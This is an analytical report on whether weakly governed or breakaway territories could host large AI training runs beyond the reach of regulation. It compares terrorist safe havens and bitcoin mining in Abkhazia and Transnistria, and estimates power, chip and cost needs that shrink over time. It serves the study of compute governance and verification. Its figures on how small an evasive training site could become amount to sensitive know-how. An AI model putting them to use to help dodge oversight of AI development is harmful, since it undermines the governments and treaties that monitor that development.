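Al-Qaeda had much more success in neighbouring Kenya. It moved people and money through Nairobi, bombed the American embassy there in 1998, and in 2002 attacked a hotel and an airliner near Mombasa. Kenya had banks, airports and reasonable stability, but its police were poor at finding terrorists. It was also a sovereign state, so foreign forces could not simply attack a suspected base. The Combating Terrorism Center similarly argues that Afghanistan was useful to al-Qaeda because the Taliban government protected the group.

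In 2003 Menkhaus, who has written about Somalia, argued that terrorist networks, like mafias, seem to flourish where states are "governed badly rather than not at all". In a collapsed state, a foreigner is conspicuous because few others live there, and nobody protects him from kidnappers, blackmailers or a host who wants a reward. His local partners' enemies become his too. A weak state usually has a large foreign community he can blend into, and police who take bribes but still limit ordinary crime.

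One of Menkhaus's examples suggests both that a foreigner can stay in a collapsed state for years and that a long stay is risky. A foreigner whom American officials suspected of a role in the 1998 embassy bombings lived in Mogadishu for more than four years as co-owner of a hotel. Local, Kenyan and American forces seized him there in March 2003. One rumour was that a rival clan had betrayed him, and another was that his business partner wanted the whole hotel. The United States released him in 2008 without charge, so the case is better evidence of how Somali hosts might treat a foreigner with a bounty on him than of how terrorists hide. Menkhaus argues that almost anyone can arrange a short stay in such a place, but that grievances and the risk of betrayal build up with time. He therefore expects collapsed states to serve mainly for moving people, money and goods into neighbouring countries.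 A data centre would have to stay for years, so it would face the risks of a long stay.

*Weak States and Global Threats* (Patrick, 2006) puts more weight on the economy. It argues that weak but working states such as Pakistan and Kenya give a group access to the world's banks, telephones and transport, which a collapsed state cannot offer. In its 2011 counterterrorism strategy, the White House promised to keep al-Qaeda out of "ungoverned spaces". That same year, ASIS International's *Too Focused on Safe Havens?* reported Patrick's view that the United States might be spending too much time and money on failed states.

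This argument implies that rebuilding a collapsed state could make it more attractive to terrorists for a time. Menkhaus notes that the country must pass through a long stage in which its government is sovereign but weak, which is the combination terrorists prefer. In his testimony to Congress, Rabasa of RAND recommended better transport in ungoverned territories because it would bring in police and judges, but terrorists could use it too. New roads and power lines in a recovering country could likewise make it more useful to an AI developer before its officials could inspect anything.

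A weak government may also have reasons not to eliminate terrorism completely. The Combating Terrorism Center describes a state that receives more foreign aid the more terrorism it has. Its leaders gain from fighting the terrorists up to a point, but once the threat is small, removing the rest would cost them money. The center thinks Kenya's government was in this position, and it cites local officials in the Philippines who profited from terrorist activity in their districts. It recommends tying aid to a government's efforts and not to the size of its terrorism problem.

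Al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate, is the main counterexample to the idea that collapsed states make poor bases. It grew up in Somalia, and since 2010 it has carried out mass killings in Uganda and Kenya. In January 2020 it killed three Americans in its first attack on US forces in Kenya. Critical Threats argues from such cases that sanctuaries in failed states let local groups train, experiment and prepare for larger attacks. But al-Shabaab is a Somali organisation with clan ties and local sources of tax, which al-Qaeda's visitors lacked in 1993. A collapsed state can therefore be a strong base for people who belong there, but an AI company would be much more like the visitors.

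### What the statistics can show

Comparisons across many countries seem at first to support the older view. The political scientist James Piazza published the best-known test in 2008, using data on 197 countries from 1973 to 2003. He measured state failure by combining the severity of ethnic wars, revolutionary wars, mass killings by governments and abrupt regime collapses. Countries with more severe failures were more likely to host groups that attacked across borders, to be the attackers' home country, and to be the target. In 2015, Bridget Coggins used data for 1999 to 2008 and found that most failing and failed states were not especially prone to terrorism, but that those at war or in political collapse were.

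Simpler counts give mixed evidence on whether terrorism is concentrated in weak states. Patrick reports that from 1991 to 2001 most individual terrorists came from poor, authoritarian countries in conflict, and that most groups on the State Department's terrorist list in 2003 to 2005 had their main bases in weak or failing states. He also cites the historian Walter Laqueur, who found hardly any terrorism in the 49 countries the UN classed as least developed. Most of the September 11 hijackers came from Saudi Arabia, which the World Bank did not rank among the worst-governed fifth of countries. The Cato Institute's *Fixing Failed States* adds that Haiti, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo regularly rank high on lists of failed states without threatening faraway countries.

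These figures are weak evidence about where an outsider would choose to settle. Piazza's measure consists largely of wars, which produce armed groups whether or not anyone moves in from abroad. Terrorism can also weaken a state, so the causation may run the other way. Most of the data are national scores, which treat Karachi and Pakistan's tribal areas as one place. A statistical model that tests for a steady rise in terrorism as states get weaker can also miss a peak at intermediate levels of weakness, where Menkhaus and Patrick would expect one.

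The case studies directly address how outside groups choose locations, but there are few of them, and the West Point comparison covers only two countries. Together they are reasonable evidence that outside groups prefer weak states to collapsed ones, but they do not establish how strong the preference is.

### From a training camp to a training run

All four of RAND's factors have a counterpart for a computing site, but the demands are very different:

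| Factor | Terrorist group | Large training facility |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and access | Telephones, money transfers, a road to its targets | Large and steady electricity supply, cooling, transport for heavy equipment, spare parts |
| Income | Local trade to tax, or donations | Investment from abroad, and a way to pay suppliers and guards |
| Favourable population | Shelter, silence and recruits | A local ruler who protects the site for years, and engineers willing to live there |
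| Invisibility | People who blend in | Very hard to achieve for a site of this size |

A developer would have more choice of location than a terrorist group, because it could send the finished weights anywhere and would not need a site near the model's users. It would also depend less on recruits, except for guards.

In most other respects, a lawless area would suit a developer less well than a terrorist group. A terrorist group that retreats to a remote valley becomes harder to find but loses some ability to operate. A developer would lose much more from the lack of infrastructure and gain little secrecy, because a large data centre is conspicuous anywhere. It would need somebody to keep inspectors and soldiers out, which a recognised government can do by refusing entry but a militia has to do by force. Al-Qaeda could also scatter into small cells, which Patrick thinks made it less dependent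 on weak states, but engineers usually keep the chips for a large training run together.

Al-Qaeda's experience may not apply to a company training AI, mainly because the company would have far more money. Al-Qaeda struggled to pay a few hundred dollars for a journey and a five-figure monthly bill for a camp. A company that could afford thousands of AI chips could easily pay such sums, and it could also bring generators, build a road and hire guards. But it would still be in danger of betrayal or a foreign strike.

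The terrorism research therefore suggests that the total collapse of a state should deter AI developers more strongly than it deterred al-Qaeda, because a training facility needs far more infrastructure than a training camp. Other businesses with heavy equipment and large electricity bills should also settle mostly where a government or a de facto state keeps the power on but enforces few rules. This prediction would be doubtful if such businesses often flourished in places with no working administration by bringing everything they needed with them.

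## What a large training site needs from its surroundings

An AI developer would have far more money than al-Qaeda had in Somalia, but it would also need much more from its surroundings. A large training site needs steady electricity, cooling, network links, chips and spare parts, as well as builders, engineers, investors, insurers and guards. In a rich country, the developer buys most of this from other companies and relies on the state for the rest. In ungoverned territory, it would have to bring nearly everything, and some inputs are much easier to bring than others.

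### One training run in numbers

Suppose a developer puts 100,000 H100 chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that this many chips would draw about 130 MW. If each chip again averages 40% of 10^15 operations per second, 90 days of training, or about 7.8 million seconds, would give a total of:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

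That is three times the threshold in California's law and 30 times the one in the EU's AI Act. Training xAI's Grok 3 took about as much compute, according to a table of estimates in *Power & grid demand*.

Drawing 130,000 kW for 2,160 hours would use about 280 million kWh of electricity, which would cost $28 million at an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh. The chips would cost over a hundred times more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. The building would add about $1.3 billion, at the $10 billion per gigawatt given in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

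The 130 MW probably leaves out cooling. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates a site's total power by multiplying what its computers need by 1.2 to 1.4, which would bring the example to between 156 and 182 MW. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s at a 27 MW site, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). At the same power per chip, 100,000 chips would need roughly 170 MW, which is within that range.

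A site of this size would have matched the world's largest in September 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so by late 2026 a site of this size has less than a tenth of the largest site's capacity.

### Electricity and cooling

A utility normally supplies the electricity, and developers care most about how soon it can deliver it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million over the site's life, while doubling the electricity price would cost $441 million. OpenAI got the first 147 MW of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, but another American company,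 Colt, needed six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW site there. A developer could therefore accept very expensive power in a remote place if it came quickly.

The developer can also generate its own power. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, more than three times what the computers in the example need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say such plants can work at sizes up to several hundred megawatts and are commonly used as a stopgap. But the equipment is scarce. Buyers wait two to three years or more for large turbines, though smaller ones arrive sooner, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold its output through 2028. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five.

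Generators also need fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kWh, so the example would use about 780,000 litres a day, or 26 road tankers of 30,000 litres each, not counting the fuel needed to power cooling. Every militia along the road could tax the tankers or stop them. A gas pipeline would remove the need for tankers but would make the site depend on whoever controlled the pipeline and the gas.

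Local power stations are the alternative. The table compares Epoch AI's power estimates for AI sites, which exclude cooling, with the rounded installed capacity of some weakly governed places.

| Site or power source | Needs | Can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 130 MW | |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | |
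| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin (planned for 2028) | 2,263 MW | |
| All generators in Somalia | | A few hundred MW |
| Enguri hydroelectric station, Georgia and Abkhazia | | 1,300 MW |
| Cuciurgan power station, Transnistria | | 2,500 MW |

Neither Abkhazia nor Transnistria has had enough spare power for the example site, though on paper either could supply it easily. The Enguri plant has its dam on land that Georgia holds and its generators in Abkhazia, so the two sides have to share the output. The reservoir runs low in winter, when Abkhazia has had long blackouts, made worse by cryptocurrency mining. The Cuciurgan plant depended on Russian gas until deliveries stopped on January 1, 2025, and Transnistria then closed factories and rationed electricity. A data centre there could lose power because of a dispute between Russia, Ukraine and Moldova.

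Somalia has a more basic problem, which is that no single electricity network there could carry 130 MW. Private companies run separate networks in its towns, powered mostly by small diesel generators and solar panels. The developer would have to build its own power station, as mines in remote areas often do.

Cooling is easier. The developer buys chillers, pumps and pipes along with the building, and in dry places it can use equipment that needs more electricity and less water. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a hot climate adds about $60 million to the lifetime cost of a 100 MW site, relative to Finland's climate, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

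### Chips, spare parts and network links

A developer would have to import spare parts as well as the original chips, because chips fail. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Engineers save the model's progress often and replace broken parts. A site could store enough spares for one run, but owners also replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a haven that lost its supplier would slowly fall behind.

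Chinese chips would free a developer from American suppliers, but they are expensive and use a lot of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei chips and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Its computers need 170 MW, and it cost an estimated $6.4 billion. At those rates, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need about 210 MW and cost about $7.9 billion, including the building. Chinese developers also want these chips. Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*).

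A remote training site needs fast network links only inside the building. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so they need very fast cables and switches, which the developer buys with the servers. The connection to the outside world can be fairly slow. A set of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes of text, which fits on a few large storage drives. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that developers can usually send training jobs to distant American data centres without losing much performance. People using a real-time service notice delays caused by distance, so a haven would be better suited to training a model than to serving customers with it.

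### Builders, staff, finance and insurance

Specialist contractors normally build data centres, and they can travel to remote sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost, so expensive labour has a limited effect on the total. Even if a remote location doubled the $1.3 billion building cost in the example, the total would rise by only about 30%.

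Persuading people to go is harder. Even in the rich Gulf states, some data-centre developers relaxed their rules on working in person during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and one analyst expected employers to add danger pay. The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which builders use to import materials. Once a site is running, researchers can direct the training from another country, but technicians must be on site to replace parts and keep the cooling and generators running.

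Finance depends more on the legal system. A bank that lends against a data centre expects to be able to seize it if the borrower defaults, which it could hardly do on a militia's land. The roughly $4.4 billion in the example would therefore probably have to come from a company or government willing to risk its own money. Few companies have that much, and governments can easily enforce rules on the richest ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

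The developer would also give up income, because customers would be reluctant to send valuable data to a building that a local commander could enter at will. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100 MW site with newer Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens at full capacity. To justify giving up that much income, the site's owner would have to value the training run itself at hundreds of millions of dollars.

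Commercial insurance normally covers fire and theft, but many policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring the chips in the example would cost about $155 million, more than five times the cost of electricity for the run. Insurers also lowered the maximum they would cover. A developer in a more dangerous place might find no insurer and have to bear the risk itself.

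### Attacks on data centres

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes also cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran's military has also publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the region, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates.

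Iran hit data centres in the Gulf states even though those states have modern air defences and host American forces. A militia would have much weaker defences. It could keep out thieves and perhaps a rival group's infantry, but few militias can reliably stop drones or missiles. A militia's enemies would usually be weaker than Iran, but armed groups in Myanmar and elsewhere already use small drones against each other.

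Brookings points out that an attacker can also stop a large cluster without destroying the chips, by damaging its cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can reinforce the buildings, go underground or install jammers, but Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably protect a site against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on its power supply. A developer that waited two years for a transformer would want a spare, which it would also have to protect.

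Copies of the data can limit the loss. Microsoft reported that Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in the 2022 invasion, but Ukraine had begun moving its data to servers abroad. A developer could keep copies of a partly trained model in another country. It would still lose its chips and many months of work in a strike, but it could resume the run if it found other chips.

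Besides providing air defence, a government keeps the roads open, deters its neighbours and can complain to an attacker's allies. A developer could hire guards, but it could not bring these other protections with it.

### Where AI compute is now

So far, developers have put most of their chips in places that supply all of these inputs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average.

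These shares are estimates, but a different method gives a similar result. Epoch AI counted known clusters of chips and found that about three-quarters of their performance was in the United States in May 2025, and 15% in China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest sites in July 2026 were Chinese. Together, the 60 or so sites had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world total, which implies a total of about 44 million. The 100,000 chips in the example would be less than a quarter of one percent of that. A haven would not need a large share of the world's chips, so national totals are little help in judging whether one could exist.

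Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the best-known map of which countries could regulate AI through the chips on their soil. They went through the regions that six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered customers in October 2023, and sorted countries by the chips available there:

- The "Compute North" had A100 or H100 chips, which developers used for training. It consisted of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, Britain, India and Singapore.
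- The "Compute South" had only the older V100, which was still good enough to run finished models. Its 13 members included Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.
- The "Compute Desert" had no such chips in a public cloud. It covered the rest of the world, including rich countries such as Norway and Qatar.

The map leaves out private clusters, Google's own chips and the number of chips in each place, and it is already out of date. It put the United Arab Emirates in the Desert in 2023, but by 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the country first of their ten for building a data centre, before allowing for the war. They found no major AI clusters publicly known to be running in Australia, Italy or South Korea, which the map put in the North. The A100 was a good training chip in 2023, but having some in a cloud region no longer shows that a country could host a frontier training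 run. On an updated map, only the United States and China would clearly belong in the top group, though the Emirates and a few other countries are building large sites.

The Emirates rose quickly because they had money, energy and American permission to import chips, and because officials could order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. A militia would have trouble matching any of these advantages. Most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it has an effective government and a large electricity grid, and it is in the Compute South on the original map. This suggests that lacking recognition is a smaller obstacle than lacking working institutions.

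### As training gets cheaper

In the example, a developer needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as training methods and data improve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the leading American ones in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, or about 1.3% of the amount in the example. A run of that size would take 90 days on about 1,300 H100s, which would cost about $40 million and draw less than 2 MW.

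In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was wide, from about five months to 14. If the central estimate held, the requirements for a model as good as the one in the example would fall like this:

| Time after the original run | FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Power before cooling | Price of chips |
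|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 130 MW | $3.1 billion |
| 2 years | 4 × 10^25 | 12,500 | 16 MW | $390 million |
| 4 years | 5 × 10^24 | 1,600 | 2 MW | $49 million |

Newer chips would lower the power needed further, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives slightly lower power figures of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s and 1 MW for 1,000.

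At 130 MW, a developer would need to find or build a major power station. At 16 MW, it could buy a set of generators and bring in about three tankers of diesel a day. At 2 MW, many towns in weakly governed places could supply the power, and a rich individual or a large criminal group could afford the chips. At that point, almost any district with a road and a reliable commander could host the site.

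This calculation probably makes catching up look too easy. Small models often learn partly from the output of larger ones, so a cheap training run may depend on an expensive one that somebody else paid for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that a model called OLMo 3.1 Think matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, but those benchmarks cover only part of what people use such models for, so the two may not be equally capable overall. A developer also has to pay for failed experiments as well as the final run.

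The leading developers can also use the better methods, and on far more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Over time, fewer places can therefore host a training run at the frontier, while more can host one that repeats what the frontier achieved a few years earlier. How much this matters depends on which danger worries a government. An older level of ability may be dangerous enough if the worry is a model that helps people make biological weapons, but a small, remote site is much less of a threat if the worry is a developer secretly building the most capable AI in the world.

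Training that needs less compute also gives developers less reason to go to a haven. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is below both the European and Californian thresholds, so a developer could do it at home without taking on the duties tied to them. Developers would want a haven for small runs only if governments tightened the rules. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so breaking the ban in a reasonable time would take hundreds of chips or more. A few hundred H100s draw less than 1 MW, which even some militia-held towns could supply.

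## Industries that have operated in weakly governed territory

No developer has publicly trained a large model in a militia-held town, but other businesses have put costly machines in places where governments are weak. If the research on terrorist bases is a good guide, businesses that use a lot of electricity should settle mostly where a de facto state or a lax government keeps the power on. Bitcoin mining is the closest test of this, because it also runs specialised chips day and night. The scam compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand show what happens when outsiders cut off a business's supplies, and oil and gas plants show how well a rich company can protect itself.

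### Bitcoin mining in Abkhazia

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. People known as miners run computers around the world that compete to process its transactions by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winners receive new coins. All miners sell the same product at the same price, so those with the cheapest electricity have a large advantage. *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a December 2024 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the electricity needed for one bitcoin at about 854,000 kWh. With the price near $97,000, a miner earned about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, while electricity in Abkhazia cost as little as half a cent.

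Abkhazia's government first legalised cryptocurrency mining and then could not stop it. According to Interfax's *Abkhazia to temporarily shut down Internet in Abkhazia to counter cryptocurrency mining* (2024), Timur Jinjolia, the head of the power company Chernomorenergo, estimated in December 2024 that mining farms were drawing 40 to 45 MW, or about 350 million kWh a year. He said this was slightly more than half of the territory's electricity shortage.

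Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Occupied Abkhazia Faces Electricity Crisis* gives a much larger estimate, attributing a loss of nearly 1.6 billion kWh a year to illegal mining, but the same article puts mining at about 1 million kWh a day, or about 365 million a year. The smaller figure is more believable. JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia; owner said to be "influential person"* reports that total consumption rose from about 2 billion to 3 billion kWh a year after 2019, so the larger figure would mean that miners use more than half of the territory's electricity. On the official estimate, mining explains only about a third of the growth, and heating and other household use probably explain much of the rest.

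The effect on residents was still severe. In late 2024 the reservoir behind the Enguri dam ran low and Abkhazia's government ran out of money to buy Russian electricity. JAMnews reported that homes had power for 4 hours and 40 minutes during the day. Schools closed for a week. Mining machines need a constant connection to the bitcoin network, so internet providers disconnected the whole territory at officials' request from midnight to 7 a.m. on December 10, according to ForkLog's *Abkhazia Shuts Down Internet to Combat Illegal Mining*. The providers disliked losing income, and a longer shutdown would also have disabled cash machines and petrol stations.

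On December 18, one member of Abkhazia's parliament shot another dead while legislators were considering a ban on cryptocurrency mining. Benson (2024) called the motive unclear in *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side*. Eyewitnesses told JAMnews that the argument was about whether to ban mining completely or allow it at small hydroelectric plants (*Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*).

The police have mostly caught small miners. In the summer of 2024, a man in Sukhumi, the capital, bought a 3.5 kW machine for about $1,500 and ran it on his balcony, expecting to recover the cost in six months. Officers confiscated it while he was at work, and television showed his home on the crime news. Owners risked criminal charges only if their farm exceeded a certain size, and the interior minister complained that whenever police found one that big, several owners appeared who had divided the power among themselves.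 The head of customs doubted that new laws would help, saying that the authorities didn't catch or prosecute even murderers.

Many residents distrusted the Interior Ministry and suspected that officials were protecting the biggest farms. After police found a farm in the former mining village of Akarmara, social media users claimed that its owner was close to the president. Nobody has proved the claim. The ministry published its account a week late and named two ordinary local residents as the owners.

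Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025) reports that the authorities identified 2,059 mining devices in 2024. If each used 3.5 kW, they drew about 7 MW, roughly a sixth of the official estimate for the industry. Officials needed a court order to destroy confiscated machines, so the warehouse where they stored them filled up.

Abkhazia prohibits the import and use of cryptocurrency mining equipment until the end of 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia*. Police have continued their raids. In September 2026 they took 45 machines from a house in the village of Pakuash, according to *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026) by Apsnypress, the official news agency, and at the end of November officers found three more in a flat.

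Electricity meters may be doing more than the raids to curb mining. The power company has fitted them across much of the territory, and Apsnypress' *«Черноморэнерго» наводит порядок в сетях Абхазии* (2026) says they have cut the load on the network by 30 to 40%. The agency speaks for the government and does not mention mining, so the figure is weak evidence about miners. But people who pay for every kilowatt-hour have a reason to switch off a mining machine or a heater.

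Miners have also flocked to Svaneti, a mountain region that Georgia's government controls. *Meters to kill Mountain Crypto?* (Lomsadze, 2026) describes how the state supplied free, unmetered electricity there to help residents and tourism, and residents used it to mine. Cheap electricity and the lack of meters were therefore enough to attract the industry without a breakaway government. Weak policing in Abkhazia mattered mainly because it allowed people to keep taking underpriced power.

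An AI developer could hardly copy the balcony miners. Bitcoin machines work independently, so thousands of them can be spread across flats, barns and workshops, but a large training run cannot be scattered like this. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need about three times as much electricity as Abkhazia's whole mining industry, so officials looking for the cause of a blackout would find the site first.

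### What Russia gives Abkhazia, and takes away

Russia supplied much of the electricity that allowed Abkhazia to tolerate cryptocurrency mining. For years it covered the territory's shortage free or at a discount. In late 2023 it began charging about 4 cents per kWh, eight times the lowest local price that RUSI reports, and billed Abkhazia 900 million rubles for two months of electricity. Every imported kilowatt-hour that miners used then cost the territory money.

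In September 2024 Russia began charging Abkhazia full market rates for electricity after it failed to pass a law letting Russian citizens buy homes there, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. In November, protesters stormed the parliament over a deal favouring Russian investors, and the president resigned. Russia then suspended almost all its funding except pensions. Benson quotes the acting leader, Badra Gunba, as saying it was "extremely difficult" to continue without Russian support. On December 23 Russia resumed free electricity deliveries, promising a total of 327 million kWh, nearly as much as miners were using in a year.

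Abkhazia remains almost as dependent on Russian electricity as it was then. Interfax's *Абхазия закупила в ноябре в России почти 10 млн кВт.ч электроэнергии* (2026) reports that the reservoir's water level was 50 metres higher in November 2026 than a year earlier, and that the energy minister expected a winter without rolling blackouts. But Jinjolia put the annual shortage at 600 to 700 million kWh. He said that without free Russian supplies, covering the shortage would cost 3 to 3.5 billion rubles a year, more than the 2.5 billion the company was collecting for electricity.

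Running the example site all year at 130 MW would take about another 1.1 billion kWh, which would more than double the shortage. A developer would need Russia's agreement to get that electricity, and bribing a minister in Sukhumi would not be enough. Russia could end the arrangement by raising the price or letting the contract lapse.

### Transnistria's idle power station and the ban in Donbas

Transnistria tried to attract cryptocurrency miners. In 2018 it passed a law giving mining a clear legal basis, and in 2019 a state-backed technology park offered foreign miners electricity at $0.043 per kWh. RUSI compares this with 2024 prices of $0.073 in Kazakhstan and $0.127 in the United States. The territory had a 2,500 MW power station and Russian gas that it hardly paid for, since the supplier added the cost to a debt of about $7 billion that nobody expected Transnistria to repay.

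Few foreign miners came, apart from Russians. RUSI cites the Moldovan organisation Anticoruptie, which found that the main investors were Russians, most with links to the gas supplier Gazprom. RUSI does not establish why other foreign miners stayed away. They may have feared for their property in an unrecognised territory, and the full-scale war in neighbouring Ukraine gave them another reason from 2022. The park's website was still running that year but later disappeared.

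The industry still depended on recognised countries for equipment and banking. Transnistria could pass its own mining law but had no control over the banks its investors used. Anticoruptie reported that one offshore company spent $8.7 million on mining equipment for Transnistria in January 2018, paying through a Latvian bank. The US Treasury targeted that bank for money laundering the following month.

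RUSI also argues that Russia used mining in these territories to fund political interference and avoid sanctions. Much of its evidence concerns the connections of the people involved, and it does not trace coins from a Transnistrian mining farm to a political operation. The weaker claim, that mining there needed Russia's consent, has much better support.

Russian gas deliveries to Transnistria stopped on January 1, 2025. On January 31, its leaders ordered electricity cut off to the zone they had created for cryptocurrency mining, as IPN's *Cryptocurrency farms banned in Transnistrian region* reports. They then repealed the 2018 law. The Supreme Council of the Pridnestrovian Moldavian Republic's *The Amendments to Economic Laws, part II* (2025), a summary from the territory's own parliament, gives the gas cut and the economic crisis as the reasons. Moldova's government also required that gas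 bought for the territory with EU help serve residents and social needs, not crypto farms.

Całus (2025), in *Transnistrian gas crisis as Moscow's political tool*, reports that a Hungarian company has delivered gas to Transnistria since February 2025, replacing the old supply, and that firms in Dubai with links to Moscow have paid for it. Deliveries have normally been about 3 million cubic metres a day, just over half the earlier level. When the payments stopped in November 2025, deliveries fell by about a third, the steelworks and a large textile producer shut down, and the power station switched to coal.

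The supply was still unreliable a year later. PRO TV Chișinău's *MGRES a trecut din nou pe cărbune* (2026) reports that the power station went back to coal from November 13 to 20, 2026, and again on November 27. Coal is a poor substitute because, according to Radio Moldova's *Technical incident at MGRES forces brief blackout as plant shifts to coal stocks*, the plant was built for coal from Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and the war prevents it from importing any. A fault in February 2026, a day after an earlier switch to coal, blacked out part of the region for about an hour.

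The figure of 2,500 MW can be misleading. The generators could supply the 130 MW example site 19 times over, but only if somebody paid for the fuel and could deliver it. If the station gets about 3.5 kWh from a cubic metre of gas, the site would need roughly 0.9 million cubic metres a day. That is 30% of the normal deliveries that Całus describes, and nearly all of the 1 million a day reported in Interfax's *Transdniestria extends state of economic emergency until July 17* (2026), which gives lower volumes than Całus does.

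Donbas had a similar industry under closer Russian control. Ukraine's security service said it had found several cryptocurrency mining sites in separatist-held areas, and that mining and smuggling were the separatists' only sources of finance (Ukrainian News Agency, *SBU Detects Cryptocurrency Mining Farms In Separatist-Held DPR, LPR Territories*). The service was fighting those separatists, so its account needs some caution. RUSI's unnamed sources described a mining centre at a metals plant in Donetsk, protected by Russia's security service.

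Russia declared the region part of its own territory in 2022, then banned mining there from January 2025 until March 2031. Meduza's *Russia bans cryptocurrency mining in the Caucasus and occupied Ukraine* (2024) lists Donetsk and Luhansk beside Chechnya and other republics of the North Caucasus. Interfax (2026) reported that the ban was still in force in August 2026. Some machines may have kept running, particularly if security officials were protecting them, but Russia was now making the rules in a region it had helped to put beyond Ukraine's control.

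### Why cheap power matters less for AI

Electricity prices can decide whether bitcoin mining is profitable. RUSI's figures put the cost of electricity to mine one coin at $36,739 in Transnistria and $108,509 at the average American price. With bitcoin at $97,000, and before equipment costs, a miner in Transnistria would have made about $60,000 per coin, while one paying the average American price would have lost more than $11,000. American miners usually pay less than the national average for power, so the real gap was smaller, but it was still a good reason to consider places like Transnistria.

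AI chips cost far more than mining equipment per kilowatt of power they use. The Sukhumi miner paid about $430 per kilowatt, while the chips in the training example cost about $24,000 per kilowatt. The table applies Transnistria's old electricity price and the American average to 90 days of mining and 90 days of training.

| | One bitcoin machine | Example training site |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 3.5 kW | 130,000 kW |
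| Price of machine or chips | $1,500 | $3.1 billion |
| Electricity at $0.127 per kWh | $960 | $36 million |
| Electricity at $0.043 per kWh | $325 | $12 million |
| Saving | $635 | $24 million |
| Saving as a share of equipment price | 42% | 0.8% |

Comparing the saving with the full price of the chips makes the saving look slightly too small, because a developer can reuse the chips after one training run. If the chips last four years, 90 days of use costs about $190 million. The cheaper electricity would then reduce the combined cost of chips and power from about $227 million to $203 million, a saving of roughly 10%. A company in a stable country would have little reason to move to a breakaway territory for that discount.

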